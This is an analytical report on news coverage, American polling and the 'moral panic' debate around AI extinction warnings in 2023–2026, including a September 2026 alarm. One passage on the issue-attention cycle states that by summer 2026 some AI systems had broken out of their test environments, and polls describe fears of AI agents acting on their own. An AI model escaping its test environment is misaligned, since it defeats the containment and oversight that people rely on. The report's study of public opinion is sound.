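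Suppose every article on existential risk had an advantage of that size, with five times as many readers as any other article about harm from AI. Then 7.2% of the articles would get about 28% of the readers. Critics could therefore be right that extinction seems to be everywhere, even though researchers find it in few articles.

One likely reason newsrooms didn't publish more of these stories, despite their popularity, is that reporters need an event to report, such as Coxon's resignation. Companies release products every week, and courts and schools also provide a steady supply of AI stories, but for most of 2022–24 there was little new to report about extinction.

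### Why a quotation costs less than an investigation

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Freethink quotes, argued in 2024 that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. A reporter covering Coxon's thread could quote it, ask Anthropic for a comment, call a professor who disagreed and publish the same afternoon. The article would be accurate even if Coxon was wrong, because it would only report what he said.

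In 2016, ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked which of them faced new charges over the next two years. This took a long time, but it was possible because the records were public. A reporter who wants to know whether Anthropic can control its next model has no such records to request. The model, the test results and most of the people who understand them are inside the company.

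Reporters therefore depend on what people in the industry choose to tell them. In 2018 this dependence mostly produced flattering stories about products. J. Scott Brennen, who led the Reuters Institute study, pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting as part of the background. By 2026 the industry sources included Coxon, his former colleague Evan Hubinger and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Newsrooms could produce alarming stories while relying on insiders as heavily as before.

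Another easy way for newsrooms to use a dramatic claim without endorsing it is to phrase the headline as a question. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) came out three days after Coxon's thread, and its full headline includes the question of whether AI could "really kill us all".

Newsrooms also have a reason other than money for negative coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that a journalist who congratulates a company on its great AI isn't holding anybody to account. By that standard, a newspaper with no interest in clicks would still publish more criticism of AI companies than praise.

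### Too credulous or too dismissive?

Weiss-Blatt's main complaint is that journalists repeat extinction warnings without naming the communities and donors behind them. She means effective altruism and the overlapping rationality movement, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better. She holds three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and notes that the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. She wants reporters to ask who is giving each warning about runaway AI, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work.

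She also says that doomsday scenarios "flooded" the media in 2023. The content studies don't support this as a description of AI news in general, but they can't rule it out for a few months of that year. One of her figures comes from a British analysis from early 2023, in which only 13% of headlines were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% presumably included neutral headlines, as well as warnings about cheating and misinformation, so the figure is weak evidence of how much coverage was about extinction.

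Nobody seems to have tested the complaint about missing context. Allaham and colleagues recorded which harms an article mentioned, but not whether it named anyone's funders. A small team could check this by reading all of the roughly 1,200 articles in the 27-country sample that mention existential risk.

Weiss-Blatt's questions are good, but reporters should also put them to people who dismiss the danger or promise that AI will cure cancer. The questions can help reporters check whether their sources are independent. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, a reporter who quotes a campaigner and then a chief executive who agrees may think she has two independent sources when both got the idea from the same place.

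In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) argues that advertising-funded media worked themselves into a frenzy over Coxon and left out words like "corruption" and "deregulation". He gives screenshots of headlines rather than a count. The earlier studies found far more articles about societal harms than about extinction, but coverage in September 2026 could easily have been different.

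Bode also gets the warnings wrong. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness. The argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on awareness, because a machine could outwit people without being aware of anything.

The opposite complaint is that journalists long treated serious warnings as eccentric. One example is the Scientific American article that called Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous before describing them. In a book about the rationalists, the journalist Tom Chivers wrote that they had taken a "niche, practically dystopian-science-fiction idea" and made people take it seriously, which implies that most people hadn't done so before. The content studies can't test this complaint either, because they would have counted both a mocking column and a respectful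 interview as articles about existential risk. To settle the matter, researchers would have to code the tone of articles from before and after 2023. They might find that both complaints are justified, with ridicule more common before 2023 and uncritical repetition more common after.

Either way, the coverage could serve readers badly. Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that two weeks of coverage had left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

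### The issue-attention cycle

Interest in most alarming issues fades even when nobody has solved the problem. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to domestic problems usually reflects a regular cycle of alarm and boredom more than any change in the problems themselves. The economist called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and worries some experts, but the public takes little notice.
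2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** After some dramatic event, people suddenly become alarmed, and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually in stage two.
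5. **Post-problem.** Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but remains higher than it was at the start. Any institutions that governments created in the meantime usually survive.

The years from 2023 to 2025 seem to fit Downs's stages. Weiss-Blatt describes a burst of alarm in 2023, strict new bills soon afterwards, and then a shift in mood as people came to see AI more as an opportunity than a threat. On this reading, September 2026 was an unusually strong example of the revivals Downs expected in stage five.

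That is only an impression, because Allaham and colleagues' results combine 2023 with the years on either side, and no count of articles or searches for September to December 2026 has turned up. The available evidence is indirect. Coxon's thread gained few new views after its first week, but newsrooms kept covering the story for longer. On 28 September, CNN published *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), which describes how Molly Kinder stopped dead when she read the warnings on her phone while walking home after taking her children to school. The feature is typical of alarmed discovery because it is about the people who hear the warnings rather than those who give them. It shows that coverage lasted nearly three weeks, but not how much there was.

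Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and it wasn't exciting in itself. Superintelligence meets the first condition to an extreme degree, since nobody has suffered from it yet. Because it doesn't exist, people have no daily reminder of it, as they do of inflation when they shop. It also meets the second, because AI companies, their investors and many of their customers would lose something if development slowed. It is less clear whether it meets the third, because extinction is exciting to read about but offers very little to film. Downs noted that interest in the causes of the 1960s riots fell sharply once television stopped showing the riots every night.

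New events can interrupt the decline. *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who explains that journalists move on to fresher stories unless something keeps drawing them back, and that they find it hard to make a compelling story out of consensus. Donald Trump's dismissal of the fears as a hoax may therefore have kept them in the news more than another letter from worried scientists would have.

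The cycle fits AI less well in one important respect. Downs believed that problems were usually at their worst before the public noticed them, and that attention then faded for reasons unrelated to the problem's severity. But AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and by the summer of 2026 some had broken out of their test environments. A second wave of alarm could be a response to those changes. Critics have also said that Downs neglected how connected issues can sustain attention, and AI is connected to jobs, schools and electricity bills.

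Monthly counts of articles would help distinguish between these explanations. If the cycle is driving coverage, the counts should fall through the winter whatever AI companies do. If coverage is following the technology, the counts should rise again after each serious incident or major advance.

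## What people say they believe, and what they do

Several pollsters questioned Americans about AI in the three weeks after Coxon's thread, and most respondents said they were worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the highest figure, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

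For *Politico*, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 September how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of those asked, 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

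On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

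In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in a *Politico* poll, about half thought that leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, and only 26% called the warnings marketing.

### How the same beliefs produce opposite majorities

A poll from a few months earlier seems to contradict this. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and only 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The pollsters asked different questions, and the wording alone could account for most of the gap, so the two polls don't show that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

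In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 25 put the chance of extinction from AI at 60%, 45 put it at 10%, and 30 put it close to zero. If a pollster asks whether they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, the first two groups will probably say yes, which makes 70%. If another pollster asks whether AI is likely to cause extinction, only the first 25 people will say yes. One newspaper can then report that 70% fear for humanity's survival, and another that 75% don't expect extinction, even though people's beliefs are the same in both polls.

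More people are very concerned about extinction than think it likely, and people who put the chance at about 10% account for the difference. Their views are consistent. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of over 10% helped to start the September alarm, could truthfully say both that he is very concerned and that extinction is unlikely.

The polling company YouGov used yet another wording in March 2026, when it asked about "a technology" ending the human race and did not name AI.

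| Source | When | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 41% concerned, 45% not |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
| The Express Tribune, on *Politico*'s poll | September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate, 37% significant or almost certain |
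| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned, 25% not |

Even the answers to a single question can support two different headlines. Most of *Politico*'s respondents saw at least a moderate risk, but fewer than half called it significant.

Answers to policy questions depend just as much on how the question is asked. *Politico* offered two options, and 48% wanted to pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Presumably many people would prefer a slowdown but will choose a pause if the only alternative is to continue. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute,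 found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause. Campaigners can therefore cite figures from 30% to about 65% for American support for a pause.

### Why concern overstates priority

When a pollster brings up extinction, people can say they are "somewhat concerned" without ranking it against rent or hospital bills. AI fares much worse when pollsters ask people to choose between priorities.

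Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues. Of the whole sample, 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two. So about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares approximate, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to people's political priorities.

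That was before September. Seven weeks after Coxon's thread, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities for the midterm elections, according to a Gallup poll reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 67% for a world war, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public will say this about aliens, some of the 44% probably reflects a general readiness to agree that terrible things might happen. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to choose no more than three likely causes of extinction, AI was not among the top three, which were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

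Everyday worries are also more common than fear of extinction. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, about twice as many as feared that it would end the human race.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. This fits a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults, which ended on 2 April, in which 61% expected AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expected it to affect their own life a lot. Jain compares the situation to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court overturned it. If he is right, the low priority people give AI now is a poor guide to how they would vote after a serious accident.

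### Did September change anyone's mind?

Quinnipiac asked Americans before and after Coxon's thread whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm than good, and in September 53% did. Fear of AI had already grown before the thread, with the March figure up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

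This is decent evidence that the warnings didn't turn people against AI in general, but weak evidence about fear of extinction. Someone could read Coxon's thread, become frightened about 2030, still find a chatbot useful for planning dinner, and so give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March.

Attitudes to caution also look stable, though the comparison is rougher. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (Civita, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from nine months later, in which 81% said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront and 14% disagreed. Support was already at 80% before the September warnings, so there was little room for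 them to increase it.

Pew Research Center (2026) has run the longest survey series, asking people since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
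| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading and the earlier wave of extinction warnings reached the press. Concern then stayed level for three years while AI became far more capable. But the question doesn't measure how strong the concern is, so a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is very frightened now would give the same answer both times. On a more specific question, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

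By contrast, two YouGov headlines report rising concern about AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* draws on a poll of 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out on 18 September. Neither headline shows that the September warnings caused the rise, which may have started months earlier.

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race would be the best test. In late 2024, 36% of 1,110 American adults were concerned about that, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The figure has almost certainly risen since, because by September 2026 it was well above 36% among both liberals and conservatives. But the two surveys were nearly two years apart, so nobody can tell from them how much of the rise came in one week. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 adults the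 same AI questions in February–March and again in June–July. Another round would help separate the effect of September from the trend already under way.

### Who moved

Liberals account for most of the change since 2023 in concern about AI ending humanity. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives.

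Answers to other questions have shifted similarly. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. In June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to a Pew analysis reposted by prorevnews as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders report that by September 2026 about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

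Party politics is probably the main reason. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and backed rapid AI development, and people often judge a policy by who supports it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) has the best evidence. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, though confidence across the whole public barely changed. Supporters of both parties saw the same technical advances, so those advances can't easily explain why confidence rose in one party and fell in the other.

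This explanation is incomplete. If conservatives had simply followed Trump, their fear of extinction should have fallen, but it stayed the same. Perhaps events increased their fear while loyalty to Trump reduced it. Even among Trump's voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 44% wanted a pause.

How often people use AI might also matter. YouGov (2026) found that in March 2026 very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% against 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% against 28%). People who rarely use a product may see more of its risks than its benefits. But in YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of those who used AI often were concerned about it ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used it. So regular use doesn't obviously reassure people, and some liberals may avoid AI because they already fear it.

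Age may also explain part of the shift. Young adults' concern has kept rising, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and young Americans lean left. Comparing liberals and conservatives of the same age could test this. Democrats also rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in Saad's Gallup poll, so they may simply have been worried about more things in 2026. If so, the gap should narrow or reverse under a Democratic president.

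None of these groups is uniform. Clearer Thinking studied what frightens people about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Its full model explained only 8% of the variation between people. The study combined sixteen worries, so it can't rule out a partisan gap on extinction in particular, but it suggests that politics is a poor predictor of how worried someone is overall.

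### What worried people do

Most people still use AI. In YouGov's spring survey, 37% of Americans used it at least once a week and only 26% never used it. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use it every week. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users are worried about AI.

Subscribing to ChatGPT is weak evidence that someone's fear of superintelligent AI is insincere, though critics sometimes treat it as hypocrisy. A person can fear a future superintelligence and see no danger in a program that drafts letters. Cancelling one subscription would also make no noticeable difference to what OpenAI builds.

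Protest is a better test, and there has been little of it. No reliable national count of demonstrators seems to exist. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of "a small group", in the caption's words, outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

Opposition to data centres, by contrast, has led to action. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed having one in their own community, and The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) describes data centre construction as one of the most potent AI battles of the midterms. Local opponents, concerned mainly about electricity costs, water and noise, have already stopped or delayed dozens of projects. Americans will evidently organise against AI when it affects them directly and a local board can refuse permission.

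Voters who feared extinction had no obvious party to choose. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better at handling it. The absence of an extinction vote in November therefore doesn't show that nobody would have voted on the issue if given a clear choice.

There is less evidence about anxiety than headlines suggest. Landymore's title describes most Americans as "terrified", but *Politico* asked them to rate a risk, not to describe their feelings. YouGov did ask about feelings in its spring survey and let people choose as many words as they liked. 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful", and 14% chose "overwhelmed". These answers predate September, and they don't show how severe anyone's anxiety was. To measure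 that, researchers would need a standard anxiety questionnaire, preferably given to people they had already interviewed before the warnings.

The gap between belief and conduct also appears outside AI. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. Most of those who agreed presumably went on studying, working and making plans.

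### Insincere, helpless or rational?

Some respondents may not believe what they tell pollsters. They may want to express dislike of AI companies, or they may invent an opinion on the spot because they were asked for one. The 25% who said aliens might well wipe out humanity are a reason to be cautious about taking such answers at face value.

Others may believe it and feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to Ortutay and Sanders and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," though his main worry was losing his job. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 67% thought the government probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey tended to see the development of advanced AI as inevitable, even though most wanted to pause it.

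People might also stay at home because one person's effort achieves so little. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%, and thinks that a campaign by a million people could cut it to 9%. If each of them contributes equally, then by joining she reduces her own chance of being killed by

0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. An American runs roughly that risk of dying by driving one mile. If the meeting is a mile away, she loses about as much safety on the way there as she gains by attending.

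But this reasoning only works if she cares about nobody else. A one in 100 million chance of saving eight billion people amounts to 80 lives on average, which is a lot for one evening. So a believer who stays at home for this reason must either be fairly selfish or doubt that the campaign would succeed, in which case she is closer to Theusch. The calculation does explain how 86% of Americans could support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if development slowed, while hardly any of them protest. A law binds everyone at once, whereas a protester acts with little effect on her own. But agreeing with a pollster takes almost no effort, so insincere respondents would support the standards too.

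Researchers could separate these explanations by polling the same people again a month later, when invented opinions should have changed but real beliefs should be mostly the same. They could also offer people money now in exchange for a larger repayment in 2035, since the winner of an ordinary bet on extinction could never collect. Anyone who truly expects to be dead by then should accept the offer, but so would people who are short of cash.

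A researcher could distinguish helplessness from self-interest by recruiting people who fear extinction and telling a random half of them about a successful campaign, such as one in which a town stopped a data centre. People who had felt helpless should then become more willing to write to their representative. People who hadn't written because a single letter changes nothing should be no more willing after hearing about the campaign, but more of them should write if the researcher cuts the effort to one click. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

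## Whether the alarm is a moral panic

Sociologists use "moral panic" to mean a burst of public alarm, out of proportion to the threat, directed at a group or thing believed to endanger society. This differs from panic in the everyday sense, which does not describe people who tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity and then go to work as usual. Critics who call fear of superintelligence a moral panic usually mean only that the fear is exaggerated, which is the hardest part of the definition to establish.

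### Mods, Rockers and five criteria

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examined fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at English seaside resorts in 1964. The damage at Clacton came to about £500, but the Daily Telegraph announced a "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". According to Critcher's *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), Cohen found that reporters exaggerated the violence, predicted worse to come, and used the words "Mod" and "Rocker" until the words alone signified a threat. Arrests and convictions rose. Parliament strengthened a drugs law it was already passing, and politicians responded directly to the fights with a law on criminal damage.

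Cohen called the stock villains of such episodes "folk devils". He accepted that the fights had happened, but thought adults were reacting "as much to what they stood for as what they did", because many felt uneasy about newly affluent young people who seemed to reject their values.

The American sociologist Erich Goode and his Israeli colleague Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in 1994. They gave five criteria:

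1. **Concern.** People worry more than before about some group's behaviour. Polls, news coverage and lobbying can all show this.
2. **Hostility.** They treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
3. **Consensus.** At least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
4. **Disproportionality.** Public concern exceeds what the threat warrants.
5. **Volatility.** The alarm erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

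Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list leaves out moral soul-searching and the belief that the bad behaviour is a symptom of wider decline, both of which mattered to Cohen. Fear of being killed by a machine requires neither, so on Garland's reading a warning only about extinction would be unlikely to start a *moral* panic.

### Technopanics, cycles and hysteria

"Technopanic" is a looser term than "moral panic". In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) used it for intense reactions by the public, politicians and academics to "the emergence or use of media or technologies". In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI.

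Taken literally, this definition does not require the fear to be exaggerated, so an intense reaction to a technology that really was killing people would count as a technopanic. In practice people use the word for fears they consider exaggerated, so a writer who uses it still has to show that the fear is exaggerated. By the standard Weiss-Blatt sets for reporters, readers should also know that her co-authors work on technology policy at the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, which both favour light regulation.

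In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a repeating pattern and named it after Sisyphus, who had to push the same boulder uphill forever. People blame a new technology for some worrying change in society. Politicians hand the question to researchers, who start from scratch, ignoring what earlier researchers learned about radio or television. By the time they have an answer, people are worrying about something newer. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes a passage in which Orben asks psychologists to consider whether their part in this does society any good.

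Schools' reaction to ChatGPT went through something like the early part of this cycle. *AI in Education in the Media* describes fears of mass cheating, bans in school systems around the world, and then a shift towards adaptation from mid-2023, when the bans had proved ineffective. Fears of this kind often fade because people get used to the product. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* mentions privacy fears fading in the same way, from early portable cameras to drones. Nobody can get used to a superintelligence before one exists, so familiarity with chatbots may calm people about chatbots without giving them any information about superintelligence.

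Mass hysteria differs from moral panic. Doctors use the term for symptoms, such as fainting, that spread through a group without a physical cause. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, uses it more broadly for social anxiety about something that does not threaten a society's values. The medical meaning doesn't apply here, since there have been no reports of people catching symptoms from one another after reading about AI. The broader meaning could apply, but it would tell us very little about the alarm.

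Justified alarm is the hardest kind to tell apart from panic because the two can look the same from outside. Garland thinks the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met all five criteria for a moral panic, but when a journalist interviewed several experts on moral panics six months later, they declined to call it one. Garland suspects that they thought the label was accurate but couldn't bring themselves to use it while people were grieving. Other scholars used it years later. Garland also points out that sociologists of moral reactions have a word for overreaction and another, "denial", for underreaction, but none for an appropriate reaction.

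### What the Dutch learned from the news

Cohen and most of his successors thought the news media played a leading part in starting panics, but few of them checked whether audiences believed what they read. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, using ChatGPT's first year in the Netherlands as their case.

The study covered 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published between January and October 2023 by 17 Dutch print and online outlets. A language model rated every sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. Each article's tone was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a test of 100 sentences, the model's ratings matched a human coder's fairly well.

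Meanwhile they surveyed the same panel of adults five times. The first wave recorded how many days a week each person used each outlet, and the other four asked about ChatGPT. To link the two halves of the study, Dubèl and colleagues estimated what each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each survey:

exposure = sum over outlets of (days of use per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone)

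Suppose a woman reads a newspaper five days a week, and it ran 20 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of −0.2. She also visits a news site every day, and it ran 10 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of 0.1. Her score is 5 × 20 × (−0.2) + 7 × 10 × 0.1 = −13, so her news about ChatGPT was negative on balance. A separate score left out tone and measured only how much coverage she was likely to have seen.

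The table gives the results for the people who passed the quality checks. Only those who had heard of ChatGPT answered the last two questions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Survey, 2023 | People | Had heard of ChatGPT | Effect on society (7 = large) | Makes society better (7) or worse (1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
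| July–August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

News coverage helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among people who hadn't heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse. Over the year, the share of negative sentences in the coverage fell and the share of neutral ones rose.

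Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a moral panic. Over time, people's views became slightly more positive and they expected a slightly smaller effect on society. However, the statistical models compared each answer with the same person's previous answer, so they could measure the trend only from March–April onwards. Between the first two surveys, the average opinion of ChatGPT had become more negative and the average expected effect on society had grown. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a pause in AI development on 22 March, around the time of the second survey. Part of the later trend may therefore be a recovery from a small scare. But each average had moved by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and some of that could have come from newcomers who had only just heard of ChatGPT.

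The Dutch weren't enthusiastic either. The average answer was always on the "worse" side of the midpoint. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet*, an earlier survey of 1,489 Dutch adults, had also found that people expected a large and negative impact. But there was no sign of the rising alarm that panic theory predicts.

This is only indirect evidence about extinction warnings. The participants answered questions about a chatbot, not superintelligence, and the researchers estimated what participants read from a single self-report of their habits. No panic occurred, so the study also couldn't show what the media do during one. However, the results fit agenda-setting theory.

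### Concern, hostility and consensus

Fear of superintelligence met the concern criterion in both 2023 and 2026. Worry about AI rose sharply among Americans in 2023, and in September 2026 politicians of both parties took up the risk of extinction within days. General worry about AI hardly changed that month, so the increase may have been mostly in people's willingness to talk about it.

The hostility in a moral panic requires a folk devil. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without one, and says that having a folk devil distinguishes moral panics from natural disasters. With AI, the folk devil could be the machine, the companies building it or the people warning about it.

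The machine is the killer in the story, but it fits the role of folk devil poorly. It doesn't exist yet, it hasn't broken any of society's rules, and nobody can shame or imprison it.

AI companies fit the role of folk devil better, at least in 2026. Coxon accused two of them by name, and most Americans distrust their leaders. But Cohen's folk devils were teenagers with little power, whereas AI companies have lobbyists and lawyers. Several of their chief executives also agreed with much of the alarm. In 2023 the heads of the major companies signed the extinction statement, which blamed nobody.

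The people who warn about AI have been treated the most like the Mods. Opponents call them "doomers" and stereotype them as cult members. But only one side treats them this way, and they can answer on television. Garland writes that when the targets of outrage can defend themselves, it is more like a culture war than a moral panic. The hostility criterion is therefore not met in 2023 and is partly met in 2026, mainly because of hostility toward the companies.

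Whether there was consensus depends on the definition used. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require only minimal agreement. Stuart Hall and colleagues, who studied the British alarm about mugging in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), looked for police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors who seemed to speak with "one voice". In 2023 specialists and company heads agreed on a one-sentence statement, but researchers who worked on present harms objected at once. By September 2026 most Americans saw at least a moderate risk, as did senators as far apart as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, but the president called it a hoax. The alarm therefore met Goode and Ben-Yehuda's test in 2026 but failed the stricter test of Hall and colleagues in both years.

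### Out of proportion to what?

To show that public concern exceeds the danger, a critic needs a measure of the danger that is independent of the alarm. Cohen could compare headlines about the Mods and Rockers with repair bills. For superintelligence, the closest available measure is expert opinion.

A wording experiment in the 2023 survey of AI researchers casts doubt on how firmly they held their estimates. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. They asked a different group about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the median should have been lower, but it was 10%. The researchers may have committed the conjunction fallacy about their own field, or the mention of control may have made them think harder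 about the risk.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, to estimate the chance that various dangers would cause human extinction by 2100. For AI, the median was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. They argued for months, but their estimates hardly converged. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave it less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July of that year.

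The 17% of Americans who told *Politico* that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity are therefore far more pessimistic than most experts. But even the superforecasters' figure, multiplied by the world's roughly eight billion people, gives an expected toll of about 30 million deaths, which is about 25 times the number who die on the world's roads each year. If that estimate is right, a few weeks of frightening headlines and some proposed laws are not an overreaction.

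Critics can fairly object to multiplying a tiny probability of catastrophe by the eight billion lives at stake, because almost any probability above zero would then justify almost any alarm, including alarm about an alien invasion. A tiny probability should carry weight only if there is good reason to believe it isn't zero.

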